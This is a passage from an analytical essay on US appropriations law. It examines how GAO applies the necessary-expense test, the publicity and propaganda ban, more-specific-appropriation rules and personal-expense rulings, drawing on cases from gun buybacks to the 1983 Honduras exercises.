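If a contract passes because someone could consider it an operational expense, little office spending seems likely to fail. Other rulings raise the same worry. In 2005 GAO let the Capitol Police use an emergency fund for overtime at 14 traffic checkpoints, which cost about $1.5 million per pay period. One of the fund's purposes was "supporting national security", which GAO itself called very broad. GAO's *Office of Navajo and Hopi Indian Relocation* (2020) allowed an agency set up to relocate families to pay for a travel centre and buy cattle for a demonstration ranch, because its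 legislation let it help the tribes with the economic burdens of relocation.

GAO also describes the required connection in different ways. The Red Book says that an expense must make a "direct contribution", but also that an expense fails if its relationship to the purpose is too "attenuated". A reviewer who requires a direct contribution will probably reject some expenses that a reviewer who rejects only attenuated relationships would accept.

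GAO's reply that no single formula would suit every agency seems right, because a formula strict enough to exclude HUD's buyback might also have excluded the inspector general's. But the reply leaves open whether different reviewers would reach the same answers.

The HUD case suggests that they sometimes would not. The Los Angeles Times' *GOP Challenges Clinton's Gun Buyback Program* reported that buybacks in at least 30 cities were on hold during the dispute. In July 2000, two months after GAO's opinion, HUD (2000) announced that it would continue the buybacks. Its lawyers and the White House budget office had concluded that it had the authority. Senator Lautenberg, who wrote the original act, also thought it covered buybacks, but GAO gave his statement no weight because he made it after Congress had passed the law. The two sides never agreed, and the Washington Post's *Bush shoots down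 federal gun buyback program* (2001) reported that the next administration had told housing authorities they could no longer use the grants to buy guns.

HUD and the White House were defending one of the president's own initiatives, so their disagreement with GAO is weak evidence of how disinterested reviewers would decide. HUD thought the grants' purpose included reducing violent crime, and buying guns has an obvious connection to that. GAO thought the relevant item covered only reducing drug use, where the connection was much weaker. Much of the apparent elasticity therefore came from uncertainty about the purpose, which Congress could have reduced by stating the purpose more clearly.

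Clearer purposes would not remove all disagreement. The EEOC's tax bill arose from distributing the proceeds of a lawsuit, which was part of enforcing the law. A reviewer could therefore argue that the tax was a cost of enforcement, just as slaughter was a cost of buying bison for food. But the bison had to be slaughtered before anyone could eat them, while the commission had paid the railway workers a year before the IRS asked for the tax. GAO did not mention this difference. It said only that it could not see how paying the tax would materially contribute to the commission's work.

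## Prohibitions and more specific grants

An expense can clearly serve the purpose of an appropriation and still be illegal, because a law prohibits it or another appropriation provides for it. A reviewer checks for these in the last two steps of the necessary-expense test, which can only exclude expenses that would otherwise pass.

### The ban on "publicity or propaganda"

In the early 1950s Oscar Ewing, who ran the Federal Security Agency, went on a speaking campaign for a national health care plan. Some members of Congress objected, and in 1951 Congress barred the agency from using its money "for publicity or propaganda purposes not heretofore authorized by the Congress". Later versions of the ban cover the whole government. The current one is section 718 of an appropriation act for fiscal year 2026, according to *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), a guide to the ban by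 the nonprofit Protect Democracy.

Congress did not define either word. Under a literal reading of "publicity", an agency could hardly issue a press release, even though agencies are supposed to tell the public what they are doing. But the ban would have no effect if GAO accepted every agency's claim that it was only informing people. GAO therefore applies the ban to three kinds of communication: self-aggrandisement, covert propaganda and purely partisan material. It asks the agency to justify a disputed communication, but rejects the justification if the communication clearly belongs to one of these categories.

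The idea of self-aggrandisement comes from GAO's first decision on the ban, in 1952. The Comptroller General concluded from the scant legislative history that Congress wanted to stop publicity "tending to emphasize the importance of the agency or activity in question". In 1986 GAO found that a committee whose only function was to advise the president had violated the ban by setting up a public affairs programme and hiring a publicity expert. An agency with promotional duties has more freedom. The Commerce Department's job includes promoting commerce, so in 1975 GAO let it pay for an advertising campaign about the American economic system.

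Reviewers can still disagree about what falls into this category. In 2015 GAO accepted social media posts in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promoted its new clean water rule, because the agency was not trying to win praise for itself. But the 1952 decision referred to the importance of an agency's activities as well as the importance of the agency, and a reviewer could reasonably count writing the rule as one of those activities.

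Covert propaganda is easier to check for, because the test is whether the agency concealed its role from the audience. In 1986 the Small Business Administration sent newspapers "suggested editorials" in favour of merging the agency with the Commerce Department. GAO found a violation because the newspapers would presumably have printed the editorials as their own. In 1988 GAO reviewed material in which the Federal Trade Commission attacked the Postal Service's monopoly on letters. GAO considered the material "unquestionably propaganda" but cleared it because it identified the commission as its source.

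GAO reached both results in one decision about EPA's clean water campaign. The agency used Thunderclap, a website that posted one message from many supporters' accounts at once. EPA wrote the message in the first person, as if each supporter were speaking, and did not mention its own role. The supporters knew who had written it, but GAO found a violation because their friends and followers did not. EPA also wrote tweets for people to share, which GAO found lawful because they ended with the agency's account name.

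### Two legal opinions on the same videos

In 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services ran a campaign about new benefits under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. GAO's *Medicare Prescription Drug, Improvement, and Modernization Act* (2004) cleared the campaign's flyer and advertisements in March, despite their "significant omissions and weaknesses". In May GAO ruled that the department had broken the ban with videos made to look like television news reports. The stations knew where the videos came from, but the department had not disclosed this to viewers.

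In July the Justice Department's *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004) concluded that the same videos were not covert propaganda. The department's *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* (2005) explained that the prohibition on covert propaganda applied only to advocacy of a particular viewpoint, not to legitimate information about an agency's programmes. It added that GAO's contrary opinion did not bind the executive branch.

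Both sides accepted that the department had made the videos, but they disagreed about whether concealing the source was enough to violate the ban. The Justice Department's view fits the ordinary meaning of "propaganda", which usually involves promoting a cause. But Congress had also banned "publicity", which need not promote any particular view.

In May 2005 Congress enacted a narrower rule that barred executive agencies from paying for a prepackaged news story unless the story itself contained a clear notice that the agency had prepared or funded it. The members who negotiated the act endorsed GAO's analysis in their report. A reviewer applying the new rule can check the video for the notice without deciding what counts as advocacy.

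### Partisan material

GAO treats material as purely partisan if an agency designed it to help a party or candidate. It objects only if the material is "completely devoid of any connection with official functions". Agencies rarely publish anything that meets this standard. As of 2017, GAO had never found that an agency's informational material broke the ban by being partisan.

GAO came closest to finding a violation in 2005, when the Education Department paid for a media analysis that partly concerned whether the public thought the Republican Party was committed to education. Protect Democracy uses this as its example of partisan material. GAO held that the department could not use its appropriations for that part of the analysis, but found no violation of the ban because the rest was acceptable and the improper part had cost little extra.

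The 2025 government shutdown raised the question again. The Washington Examiner's *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats* quoted a banner on HUD's homepage that began, "The radical left is going to shut down the government". HUD's secretary, Scott Turner, said the department was just telling Americans what was going on. Common Cause (2025), an advocacy group, asked GAO to investigate, arguing that the messages served no operational purpose related to housing. A later banner also blamed the "Radical Left" but added that HUD would use its available resources to help people in need. That addition might connect the banner closely enough to HUD's functions to pass GAO's test, even if the rest was plainly partisan.

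The Office of Special Counsel, which enforces a separate law on federal employees' political activity, later declined to discipline agencies over such posts (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*). Its decision did not settle whether HUD had misused its appropriation.

The partisan category may be quite decidable, since reviewers who apply GAO's standard will usually agree. But they will nearly always approve the material, so the category does little to limit what agencies publish.

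A prohibition is also weak if it depends on a label that the agent chooses, since the agent can choose another. Since 1913 a statute has forbidden agencies to pay a "publicity expert" unless Congress has appropriated money for one. In 1935, according to GAO, the Comptroller General called the statute "ineffective" in its existing form. Agencies almost never hire anyone under that title, and the people who do publicity work often have other duties.

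### The Disinformation Governance Board

Section 872 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 normally lets the secretary of homeland security "allocate or reallocate functions" among the department's officers, and create, change or abolish its units, after notifying committees in Congress. For fiscal year 2022, section 513 of the department's appropriation act barred the department from using money "to carry out section 872" unless Congress explicitly authorised it.

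On 24 February 2022 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas signed a charter creating a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate the department's work against false and misleading information. He announced the board in April, and Senator Hagerty asked GAO in May whether the department had broken the law. The department paused the board's work later that month and abolished the board in August, before it had ever met.

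Four years after the request, GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) concluded that signing the charter had violated section 513. The department had argued that the board only gave its members a way to coordinate functions they already had. GAO began with the text of the two sections. The Homeland Security Act defines "functions" to include responsibilities, and under the dictionary definition GAO used, to "allocate" something is to designate it as a particular person's or department's responsibility.

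The charter made the board as a whole responsible for coordinating policy on disinformation, work that Congress had assigned to the department's policy office. It also required members to ensure that their own parts of the department followed the board's decisions. GAO reasoned that a member from one part of the department could therefore affect policy in another. Members could appeal to the secretary when the board did not reach consensus, but GAO did not think this was enough to prevent a reallocation.

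The board had never met, but that made no difference because the charter took effect when Mayorkas signed it. Drafting the charter was not a violation. GAO compared this with its 2021 decision about a law that barred the District of Columbia from using its appropriation to "enact" looser drug laws. In that decision, GAO held that drafting a bill and holding hearings did not count as enacting one. Hiring the board's executive director was not a violation either, because the job was in the policy office, its duties fitted that office's existing functions, and the director was not a board member.

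Signing a document costs very little, but section 513 has no exception for small amounts. GAO told the department to work out what it had spent and report a violation of the Antideficiency Act.

Because the prohibition was precise, GAO did not have to decide whether fighting disinformation was part of the department's mission, which could have been a difficult argument. The two sides still disputed what "allocate" covered. Government committees often coordinate work that their members already do, and it isn't obvious when a committee has taken over a function. GAO's conclusion would have been harder to defend if the board could only have made recommendations.

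A reviewer also has to check which prohibitions were in force at the time. The act containing section 513 became law on 15 March 2022, nearly three weeks after Mayorkas signed the charter. GAO still applied the section to the signing, presumably because a temporary funding act had carried the same condition over from the previous year.

A precise prohibition can also exclude expenses that the principal would have allowed. A statute forbids agencies to pay for telephones in private residences, which stops employees from charging personal calls to the government. In 1955 GAO applied it to staff at a sheep research station, even though they received official calls outside office hours and blizzards sometimes stranded them at home. In 1953 it had made an exception for the fire marshal at Pearl Harbor, whose extension worked only for emergency fire calls. In 1988 it let an agency reimburse business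 calls on an official's car phone, because the statute concerned residences, not automobiles. GAO relied on the statute's purpose for the fire marshal and mainly on its wording for the car phone, although it also noted that itemised bills would prevent abuse. A reviewer who used only one of these methods might have decided one of the cases differently.

### When another appropriation covers the expense

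In 1959 the Navy was having two nuclear submarines built in Pascagoula, Mississippi, but the Singing River was too shallow for them to travel safely to and from the shipyard. The Navy wanted to dredge the river with shipbuilding money. GAO agreed that the dredging was reasonably necessary for the submarines and that no law prohibited it. But Congress funded the Army Corps of Engineers to dredge rivers, so the Navy could not pay for it, even though Congress had given the Corps no money for this project.

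An agency must generally charge an expense to the appropriation that covers it most specifically, even if a broader one would also cover it. GAO explains that agencies could otherwise evade the spending limits Congress sets. A Treasury comptroller described the rule in 1894 as well established "from time immemorial", and GAO applied it in 1984 to military exercises in Honduras.

Suppose Congress gives a museum $10 million for its necessary expenses and $200,000 for repairing its roof, and the repair costs $260,000. If Congress had granted only the $10 million, the museum could have paid the whole bill from it, because keeping the building dry is a necessary expense. With both grants, the museum can spend only $200,000 on the roof unless Congress has authorised it to take the remaining $60,000 from the general grant. If using up the specific grant made the general one available, the museum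 could spend up to $10.2 million on the roof, and the $200,000 limit would have no effect.

Incidental costs also count towards the limit. If delivery of the roof tiles costs $5,000, the museum must pay for it out of the $200,000. GAO ruled similarly in 1941 that the Geological Survey, which had up to $45,000 for buying cars, had to pay for their delivery from the same money.

A specific grant can therefore leave less money available than no specific grant. In 2005 a federal appeals court held, in GAO's summary, that a $1 million appropriation for Nevada barred the Energy Department from making grants for the same purpose out of a $190 million appropriation from its Waste Fund. Congress can avoid this result by setting a minimum instead. It once provided that "not less than" $2.62 million of a regulator's lump sum was for its inspector general, and GAO held in 2015 that the regulator could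 spend more than that on the inspector general from the rest of the lump sum. If Congress had given the museum "not less than" $200,000 for its roof out of the general grant, the museum could have paid the full $260,000.

Occasionally two appropriations cover an expense equally well. The agency must then choose one and keep using it for that purpose, unless it tells Congress that it intends to change for the next fiscal year. GAO notes that officials call this the "pick and stick" rule. Suppose a laboratory could charge the calibration of its instruments to either its research appropriation or its equipment maintenance appropriation. If it chooses the research money and that runs out in August, it can't switch to the maintenance money for the rest of the fiscal year. Once the laboratory has chosen, a reviewer can tell which appropriation it should use by checking how it charged the expense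 before, even though the wording of the two grants doesn't settle the question.

The third step can be quick. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2023) considered contracts for publicising the work of the agency that runs Medicare. Three of the agency's four accounts were for Medicaid grants to states, payments to health care trust funds, and controlling fraud and abuse. None of these covered communications more specifically than the fourth, a general management account, so the agency had correctly charged the contracts to that account.

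### Contracts and grants as a way round a limit

GAO calls it an axiom that an agency may not use a contract, grant or other agreement to do indirectly what it may not do directly. In 1938 GAO refused to let an agency require a contractor to pay higher wages than the rates set under the Davis-Bacon Act, which governs pay on federal construction projects. An agency also can't settle a lawsuit by promising benefits it has no authority to provide. It can't make a grant for unspecified purposes either, presumably because the recipient could then spend the money on things outside the agency's authority.

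Congress wrote the same idea into the propaganda ban, which covers money spent "directly or indirectly, including by private contractor". The Education Department broke the ban by hiring a radio and television personality to comment regularly on a federal education law without making sure audiences knew about the contract. GAO found no violation when an economist working for the Department of Health and Human Services under a technical contract wrote opinion pieces about health reform. The economist had acted independently, and the department had neither paid for the articles nor been involved in them.

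The Defense Department's dealings with retired officers who appeared in the media as military analysts were harder to classify. The department gave the officers talking points and organised meetings and travel for them to influence public opinion about its war policies. In 2009 GAO found no violation, because the department had not engaged them to deliver particular commentary. A reviewer who cared more about the effect on viewers than about the arrangement with the officers might have disagreed.

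The axiom also covers only the agency's own money. In 1977 GAO considered a newsletter about a planned nuclear reactor. The newsletter contained material that would have been illegal if public money had paid for any of it, but none had, so there was no violation. A principal that wants to stop an activity altogether has to prohibit the activity itself, not just the use of its funds for it.

### Are the exclusions easier to apply than the first step?

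At the first step, reviewers can disagree about how closely an expense must relate to the purpose. At the third step, an agency with a specific appropriation for an item must pay for it from that appropriation. Reviewers can also check many of the facts relevant to the exclusions, such as whether a video contained a notice or whether an official signed a charter.

The exclusions are therefore probably easier to decide than the positive test, at least when Congress words them precisely. The dispute over the Medicare videos shows that reviewers can disagree about a vague prohibition as much as about a vague purpose. They may also disagree about which of two overlapping appropriations is more specific.

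Reviewers also need to search thoroughly for exclusions. A reviewer who finds a prohibition or a more specific appropriation can stop looking, but one who finds neither may have missed something. In the Medicare agency's case, GAO could say only that it was not aware of another agency with a more specific appropriation. The Navy's case depended on the duties of a different department, which someone reading only the Navy's appropriation would not have found. A reviewer who misses exclusions will approve more, so these mistakes all favour the agent.

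## Hard cases where the agent also benefits

The guns for Southwestern's power lines were of little personal use to the officials who bought them. Purchases that serve both an agency's purpose and its staff are much harder to judge. If an agency buys its employees lunch, they may work better in the afternoon and spend less time away from their desks. Lunch could therefore pass the ordinary test, which requires only a logical relationship between an expense and the purpose of the appropriation. A warm coat or a taxi home could pass too, since almost anything that makes employees more comfortable helps their agency a little.

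GAO expects employees to meet their personal needs from their salaries. An agency that also buys their lunch may be paying them twice, and might break a statute that forbids pay beyond what the law has fixed. The officials who decide that the lunch is necessary may also eat it themselves. Questions about food are so common that GAO gives them about 35 pages of the Red Book.

### The stricter rule for personal expenses

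GAO uses the term "personal expenses" for things that employees would normally pay for themselves, such as meals, commuting and professional licences. Congress can authorise an agency to pay for them, as it has for meals on official travel. Otherwise the agency needs a documented legal determination that the expense is an "essential, constituent part" of carrying out one of its statutory duties. The employee may still benefit, but only as a side effect. The determination has to rest on the relevant statutes and precedents, so a later reviewer can check the agency's reasons.

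The Red Book takes this rule from a ruling on the Combined Federal Campaign, a charity appeal among federal employees. In *Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission--Refreshments for a Combined Federal Campaign Event* (2014), GAO refused to let the commission buy food for the event that launched the appeal. The commission had no compelling evidence that food would increase donations. GAO accepted that refreshments might make staff more enthusiastic, but did not think that was enough.

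GAO's wording of the rule has changed. *Use of Appropriated Funds to Purchase Kitchen Appliances* (2004) held that an agency could buy a personal item if the agency received the "primary benefit" from it. *Department of Commerce--Disposable Cups, Plates, and Cutlery* (2014) required that the item directly advance the agency's statutory mission and that the agency's benefit clearly outweigh the employee's. A purchase that benefited the agency slightly more than its staff would pass under the 2004 wording but probably fail under the 2014 wording.

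It is sometimes easy to compare the agency's benefit with the employee's. In 1994 the National Security Agency wanted scientists and engineers to test communications equipment at remote sites. The equipment travelled in a large vehicle, so one of them would need a commercial driving licence. Driving licences are normally a personal expense, but GAO let the agency pay because sending a professional driver would have cost far more and the licence was of little personal use to a scientist. Clothing is harder to judge because employees can also wear it at home.

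### Two questions about clothing

In 1924 the Comptroller General set out two questions for deciding whether the government should pay for an employee's equipment, particularly clothing. GAO considers them still relevant:

1. Could the agency do its work as quickly and satisfactorily without the equipment?
2. Could the agency reasonably expect the employee to supply the equipment for his or her regular duties?

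The government may pay for an employee's equipment only if the work needs it and the employee should not have to supply it. To decide whether the work needs it, a reviewer considers who mainly benefits and whether the employee could reasonably be told to manage without it. To decide who should supply it, the reviewer considers how often the employee will use it and whether several people will share it.

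In 1955 GAO applied these questions to an employee who had travelled to England on official business and hired a dinner jacket for a dinner connected with the trip. His claim failed, though he may well have needed the jacket to attend, because the government could reasonably expect him to supply it himself. GAO held that he should have packed the clothes he could expect to need, and that forgetting them did not make the hire an official expense.

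In 1968 GAO let the Secret Service rent formal wear for its agents. Besides making the agents socially acceptable, the clothes were meant to make them harder to identify while they protected someone, and the agency could not reasonably expect its staff to supply their own disguises. In 1969 GAO also let the Justice Department rent morning coats for lawyers arguing before the Supreme Court. The lawyers needed formal dress to do their job properly, and each appeared there so rarely that making them buy it would have been unreasonable.

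The morning coats and the dinner jacket are harder to tell apart. GAO explained in 1988 that the government may pay if formal wear is not a usual part of the employee's wardrobe and the job seldom requires it. An official who travelled abroad in 1955 may well have owned a dinner jacket, but few lawyers probably owned a morning coat. If that is the difference, the answer depends on what people in a given job and period normally own, which no appropriation specifies. GAO refused to pay for formal evening wear again in 1965 and 1984, though by then the assumption that officials owned it was presumably weaker.

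GAO reasons similarly about clothing for bad weather. A 1946 statute lets agencies buy special protective clothing, but GAO expects employees to own clothes suited to the climate they normally live in. In 1979 it refused raincoats and umbrellas for staff who often had to go out in the rain, but in 1984 it allowed parkas for staff temporarily assigned to Alaska. When the Army Corps of Engineers asked in 2002 about insulated coveralls for near-freezing weather, GAO objected that millions of people in the Midwest dealt with such weather every day, though the Corps could still buy the coveralls if it found that safety standards required them.

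How often an employee uses something can count for or against the agency. Rare use helped to justify the morning coats, but in 1981 heavy use justified luggage for a Navy training team that travelled an average of 26 weeks a year. GAO agreed that the team should not have to supply its own bags for that much travel, but declined to set a minimum. It required that the bags belong to the Navy and stay in Navy facilities between trips, so nobody could take them on holiday. In 1924 GAO had attached a similar condition to wading trousers for Geological Survey engineers. Such conditions remove most of the private benefit, so the reviewer no longer has to weigh it.

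### When an agency may buy a meal

The basic argument against giving employees free food is that they would have had to eat anyway. In 1936 GAO refused to pay for the meals of a tax investigator on a 24-hour watch, and in 1996 it refused to pay for meals for the guards who protected the director of the Central Intelligence Agency around the clock. The rule covers snacks as well as meals.

GAO makes an exception for extreme emergencies. In 1973 it approved spending on sandwiches and coffee for special police who unexpectedly spent a night on alert because people had occupied the building that housed the Bureau of Indian Affairs. In 1975 it refused to approve meals for Treasury agents who had worked for more than 24 hours investigating the bombing of some federal offices. The bombing was over, and nobody had suggested that another was imminent.

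The other main exceptions concern travel, training, outside meetings and formal conferences. A statute covers employees on official travel. For training, the agency must show that employees need the food to get the full benefit of the training. The US Army garrison at Ansbach met this requirement in 2009 because its anti-terrorism exercise might have had to continue through mealtimes. An agency cannot meet it just by calling an event training. In 1970 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare held a "research training conference" at a hotel near its offices, but GAO refused to pay for the meals because the event was little more than a series of working sessions.

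An agency may pay for a meal at an outside organisation's meeting if the meeting is relevant to the agency's work and the meal is incidental to it, but not if the meal is the main event. In 1985 GAO refused payment where the meeting had lasted no longer than the meal. In 1993 it considered an event with breakfast from 9 to 9.30 and a speaker from 10 to 11, for which each person paid $35 whether they ate or not. GAO said the agency could pay if it confirmed these facts and the subject was relevant to its work. If the organiser charges separately for a meal, the agency may pay only if the employee also needs to be at the meal to take a full part in the meeting, and could not eat elsewhere without missing essential talks or discussions.

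Agencies generally may not buy food for their own meetings. In 2005, however, GAO let the National Institutes of Health feed attendees at a formal conference on treatments for Parkinson's disease. The food had to be incidental to the conference, attendees had to be there while it was served to participate fully, and substantial sessions had to take place when no food was served. GAO also expects a formal conference to have registration, a published agenda, scheduled speakers or panels, and a topic that matters outside the agency.

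In some of the cases GAO has allowed, the food added nothing to the bill. In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rented a meeting place for a fee that included food. GAO accepted this because the place suited the commission best and would have cost the same without food. In others, the agency could show that food helped it carry out a particular duty. In 2005 the Veterans Benefits Administration wanted to offer light meals to veterans and their families in its focus groups. A statute required it to evaluate its programmes, and it had found that refreshments attracted participants. In 2009 GAO refused lunch for a Navy command's focus group on readiness and quality of life because the command had not identified a specific statutory objective. A reviewer could not have distinguished these two focus-group cases by comparing only the meals.

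### Three reversals

Between 1998 and 2004, GAO abandoned three lines of rulings that had treated certain costs as personal expenses, each time for a different reason.

A Treasury comptroller decided in 1913 that business cards were more a convenience than a necessity, and remarked that most officials earned enough to buy their own. GAO took the same view for decades. GAO (1989) refused to pay for "identification" cards for the Forest Service's public affairs officers because the cards were no different from business cards. In GAO's *Department of Agriculture--Purchase of Business Cards* (1992), the department argued that its contracting officers needed cards to tell the public how much authority they had. GAO replied that it had applied the rule against buying business cards even to cards that employees clearly used only for official business.

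The Justice Department's lawyers rejected these rulings in August 1997. In *Use of General Agency Appropriations to Purchase Employee Business Cards* (Department of Justice, 1997), they concluded that another agency could buy the cards, which they compared to headed notepaper and staff telephone directories. They also found GAO's position hard to reconcile with its own test for necessary expenses. GAO (1998) agreed in a letter to an Army official who had asked for informal advice, saying that the old decisions rested on a "narrow, if not an incorrect" understanding of what business cards were for. Agencies may now buy cards for employees who regularly deal with the public or with other organisations.

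The wording of the grants had not changed, and GAO's general test for necessary expenses was much the same as before. GAO's mistake had been to treat business cards as a kind of social calling card, which meant that an agency could not justify the expense by showing how its staff used them.

The next reversal came because GAO had given too little weight to a statute. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions, wanted to pay for courses that prepared its actuaries for professional examinations. In 1982 GAO had treated similar courses for lawyers as part of qualifying for the job, which employees must do at their own expense. But since 1958 the Government Employees Training Act had let agencies pay for training that improves their employees' work. In *Payment of Fees for Actuarial Accreditation Examination Review* (2001), GAO overruled decisions that had ignored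 an agency's judgement that a course was useful training.

GAO still refused to let the corporation pay the examination fees. An examination tests skills but doesn't develop them, and the actuaries would keep the qualification for life, even if they left the government. The corporation had argued that accredited actuaries would be more credible when people challenged its calculations, but GAO held that this benefit made no difference.

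The kitchen appliances case began with a new headquarters for the US Pacific Command, which had 1,100 workers, about 20 kitchen areas and only a small place to buy food. The command had banned personal coffee makers from offices because of the fire risk and installed commercial ones in the kitchens for $12,210.95. It then asked GAO about refrigerators and microwaves. Under earlier rulings, an agency had to show that its staff could not easily get food nearby and that this affected their work. In 1997, for example, GAO let the Central Intelligence Agency buy a refrigerator because some employees worked in the evening, after the cafeteria had closed, and the nearest place to eat was 10 to 15 minutes away.

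In 2004 GAO dropped that requirement. It reasoned that kitchen equipment would help with productivity, health, morale, recruitment and fire safety, and that together these made the command the primary beneficiary. It also considered "what our society expects of its employers" and noted that many workplaces had such appliances. It recommended that the command adopt a written policy, keep the appliances in common areas and buy none for one person's use. Employees would still have to buy their own coffee and food.

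This is the only one of the three reversals in which GAO openly relied on a change in what people expect. The reversal is also somewhat at odds with GAO's view that an expense does not become necessary just because private businesses pay for it. GAO did not treat private practice as sufficient reason to allow the expense, but a reviewer who gave it no weight might have kept the old rule.

### Disposable cups and cutlery

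In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the Commerce Department agreed with a union to provide disposable cups, plates and utensils to National Weather Service staff. It stopped buying them in 2013 because its lawyers thought the items mainly benefited the employees. The union objected, and an arbitrator ruled against the department. The arbitrator reasoned that the agency would benefit too, because disposable items could reduce sickness and employees would spend less time washing up.

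The department then asked GAO, which took the opposite view in December 2014. GAO had seen no empirical evidence for either benefit. The department's own flu guidance did not recommend disposable cutlery, and the government's pandemic plan said that even a flu patient's utensils needed only warm water and soap. Employees could easily bring their own, and the department had pointed out that they could forecast the weather without free cups.

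The union asked GAO to reconsider, arguing that GAO had no authority to rule on a matter an arbitrator had already considered. GAO disagreed because a separate statute gives it the power to issue such decisions. In August 2015 it declined to change its answer, according to FedManager's *GAO Declines Reconsideration of Disposable Utensil Purchase Ban*, a trade news report.

GAO and the arbitrator disagreed on much the same facts. Unlike HUD and the White House in the dispute over gun buybacks, neither had an obvious stake in the result. They differed mainly in how much proof they wanted. The arbitrator accepted plausible benefits to the agency, while GAO wanted evidence and a direct link to a statutory mission. In 2004 GAO had accepted similar claims about health and productivity for the kitchen appliances without asking for figures.

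The two rulings can be reconciled, because refrigerators are shared and stay in the building, whereas each employee uses up his or her own cups. GAO had already said in 2004 that employees must buy what they consume. But it did not discuss the appliances in its decision on the cups, so readers have to work out the distinction themselves.

### The Architect of the Capitol's vehicles

Commuting is a personal expense too. In 2006 GAO told the Capitol Police that they could not run a bus from their car park to a new building, because the bus would only help employees finish their commute. The police could run a bus between buildings if their operations required it. Employees could then ride it to work, as long as carrying them required no extra government time or money.

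The head of an agency may have to decide whether a benefit for himself is necessary. GAO's *2024 Appropriations Law Forum* (2024) summarises a September 2023 decision about a former Architect of the Capitol, who used agency vehicles to travel between home and work. His family also used them, including for weekend trips to a craft brewery. GAO held that he had discretion to use the vehicles himself, provided he had properly determined that he needed them for his statutory emergency duties. That discretion did not cover his family's use, which was unrelated to government business, so the agency had broken the purpose statute by paying for it.

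Congress had also capped the price of such vehicles, and the agency had exceeded the cap by committing $49,033.64 to buy one. GAO could establish that violation without judging anyone's reasons. The family trips were nearly as easy to judge. The Architect's own commute was difficult to judge because the Architect both benefited from it and had to decide whether it was necessary.

### What precedent adds to a vague test

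Lawyers distinguish between standards, which call for judgement, and rules, which attach a fixed answer to easily checked facts. "Primary benefit" is a standard, but GAO's rulings have turned parts of it into rules. A reviewer who receives a claim for an umbrella can now look up the answer, and two reviewers who know the rulings will probably agree on it, even if they disagree about who benefits from the umbrella.

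Building up such rules takes time, many people asking questions, and an office that publishes its answers and follows them. The letter allowing business cards came 85 years after the comptroller refused to allow them. For most of that period, reviewers could easily tell what the answer was, but by GAO's own later account it was probably wrong.

The results can also look arbitrary. Until 1987, GAO did not let agencies buy Christmas decorations. It then decided that they could improve morale as other office decorations do, but it still treats Christmas cards as personal gestures, which agencies may not buy. When a new item resembles two old ones that were decided differently, the reviewer has to choose which decision to follow, as with cups and microwaves.

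Detailed rules can encourage people to meet the rule's wording instead of its purpose. GAO complains that some agencies treat one of its rulings on meals as "the loophole through which the lunch wagon may be driven". GAO wants officials to plan an event before considering whether it needs food, because an official who starts with the food can usually design an event to suit the criteria.

Rules that depend on social expectations may also expire without anyone announcing it. In 1992 GAO refused to let the Internal Revenue Service run a care centre for employees' elderly relatives, partly because American employers did not typically offer that benefit. If most employers began to offer it, a reviewer could not be sure whether the ruling still applied.

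Congress can settle such questions more quickly. A comptroller held in 1895 that people must qualify for public office at their own expense, and officials were still arguing about the details in 2001. That year GAO refused to allow payment of the actuaries' examination fees and suggested that agencies ask Congress for authority to pay them. Later that year Congress let agencies pay for professional licences and the examinations they require. In 1978 GAO refused to let courts buy coffee for jurors during trial breaks, and Congress afterwards reworded the appropriation to cover refreshments.

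## How agencies have used loose wording

Many of the agencies in the food and clothing cases asked GAO before they spent anything. Others have acted on a broad reading of their authority and defended it afterwards. Some of these relabelled an activity as something they could pay for, or divided it into pieces small enough to fit under a limit. Still others argued that a prohibition applied to somebody else, or charged another fund when the proper one had run out.

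Some of these officials were honestly unsure what a text meant, and some faced an urgent need. Better drafting can remove that doubt, but it does much less to stop an official who has already decided to go ahead. In several of the cases below, the text already contained the words a careful drafter would add.

### Relabelling: the exercises in Honduras

On 3 August 1983 the Defense Department began a six-month exercise in Honduras called Ahuas Tara II, or Big Pine II. About 12,000 American troops took part. They built one airstrip, lengthened two others and put up nearly 300 wooden huts. They also ran radar stations, trained hundreds of Honduran soldiers, treated tens of thousands of civilian patients and built a school. The department paid for most of this from its operation and maintenance appropriations, which were lump sums for "expenses, not otherwise provided for, necessary for the operation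 and maintenance of" each service.

Representative Bill Alexander asked GAO whether this was legal. The department replied that the engineering work, the radars and the civilian aid were incidental to the exercise. It also said the structures were temporary and Honduran troops had received no formal training.

This defence had some merit. Troops training abroad need somewhere to sleep, and engineers need to build things to practise their work. The appropriation was also so vague that the chairman of a House subcommittee called this kind of money a "murky world" in 1982. GAO (1984) accepted that most, if not all, of the activities helped the exercise or made American forces readier to fight in the region, but this met only the first step of the necessary-expense test.

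The bases and airstrips failed the other two steps. Congress funds military construction through separate appropriations, and it funds construction for foreign forces as "security assistance". An old statute also forbids contracts for public buildings and improvements that exceed the amount Congress has appropriated for that specific purpose. GAO therefore held that operating money could not pay for construction, except for minor projects of up to $200,000 each, which another statute allowed.

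The department's best reply was that the rules did not cover minor, clearly temporary structures. As evidence, it cited the decay of one base, Camp Sea Eagle, but the engineers had built that camp in a swamp by mistake. The Army's own regulation gave temporary latrines as its example of what exercise money could buy, but these bases could support about 3,000 troops. In late April 1984, GAO's investigators found most of the facilities in good condition and still in use by American and Honduran personnel.

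GAO's findings on the radars were more favorable to the department. GAO agreed that the cost of running them was an operating expense. The department could probably also pay for installing them with operating money, since installation was unlikely to have cost more than $200,000 at either site.

GAO's disagreement with the department over training was about the facts. Honduras had just received its first 105 mm guns, and GAO's staff had watched small American teams teach Honduran crews to use them. The department called this a "combined operations period". American military staff in Honduras said the country would otherwise have had to buy the same instruction for $250,000 to $500,000. American personnel also taught combat medicine to about 100 Hondurans, which the department described as humanitarian work by off-duty volunteers. GAO replied that troops on active duty count as on duty unless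 they are on approved leave.

GAO accepted that two armies need some safety and familiarisation instruction before they exercise together. It objected to instruction that became "formal training comparable to that normally provided by security assistance projects", and it found that the department had provided such training.

The medical care and the school were foreign aid, which Congress funded another agency to provide. The Defense Department's general counsel had told GAO that the department had no separate authority for humanitarian work but could do such work for another agency that reimbursed it. Another official told GAO that no reimbursement agreements existed.

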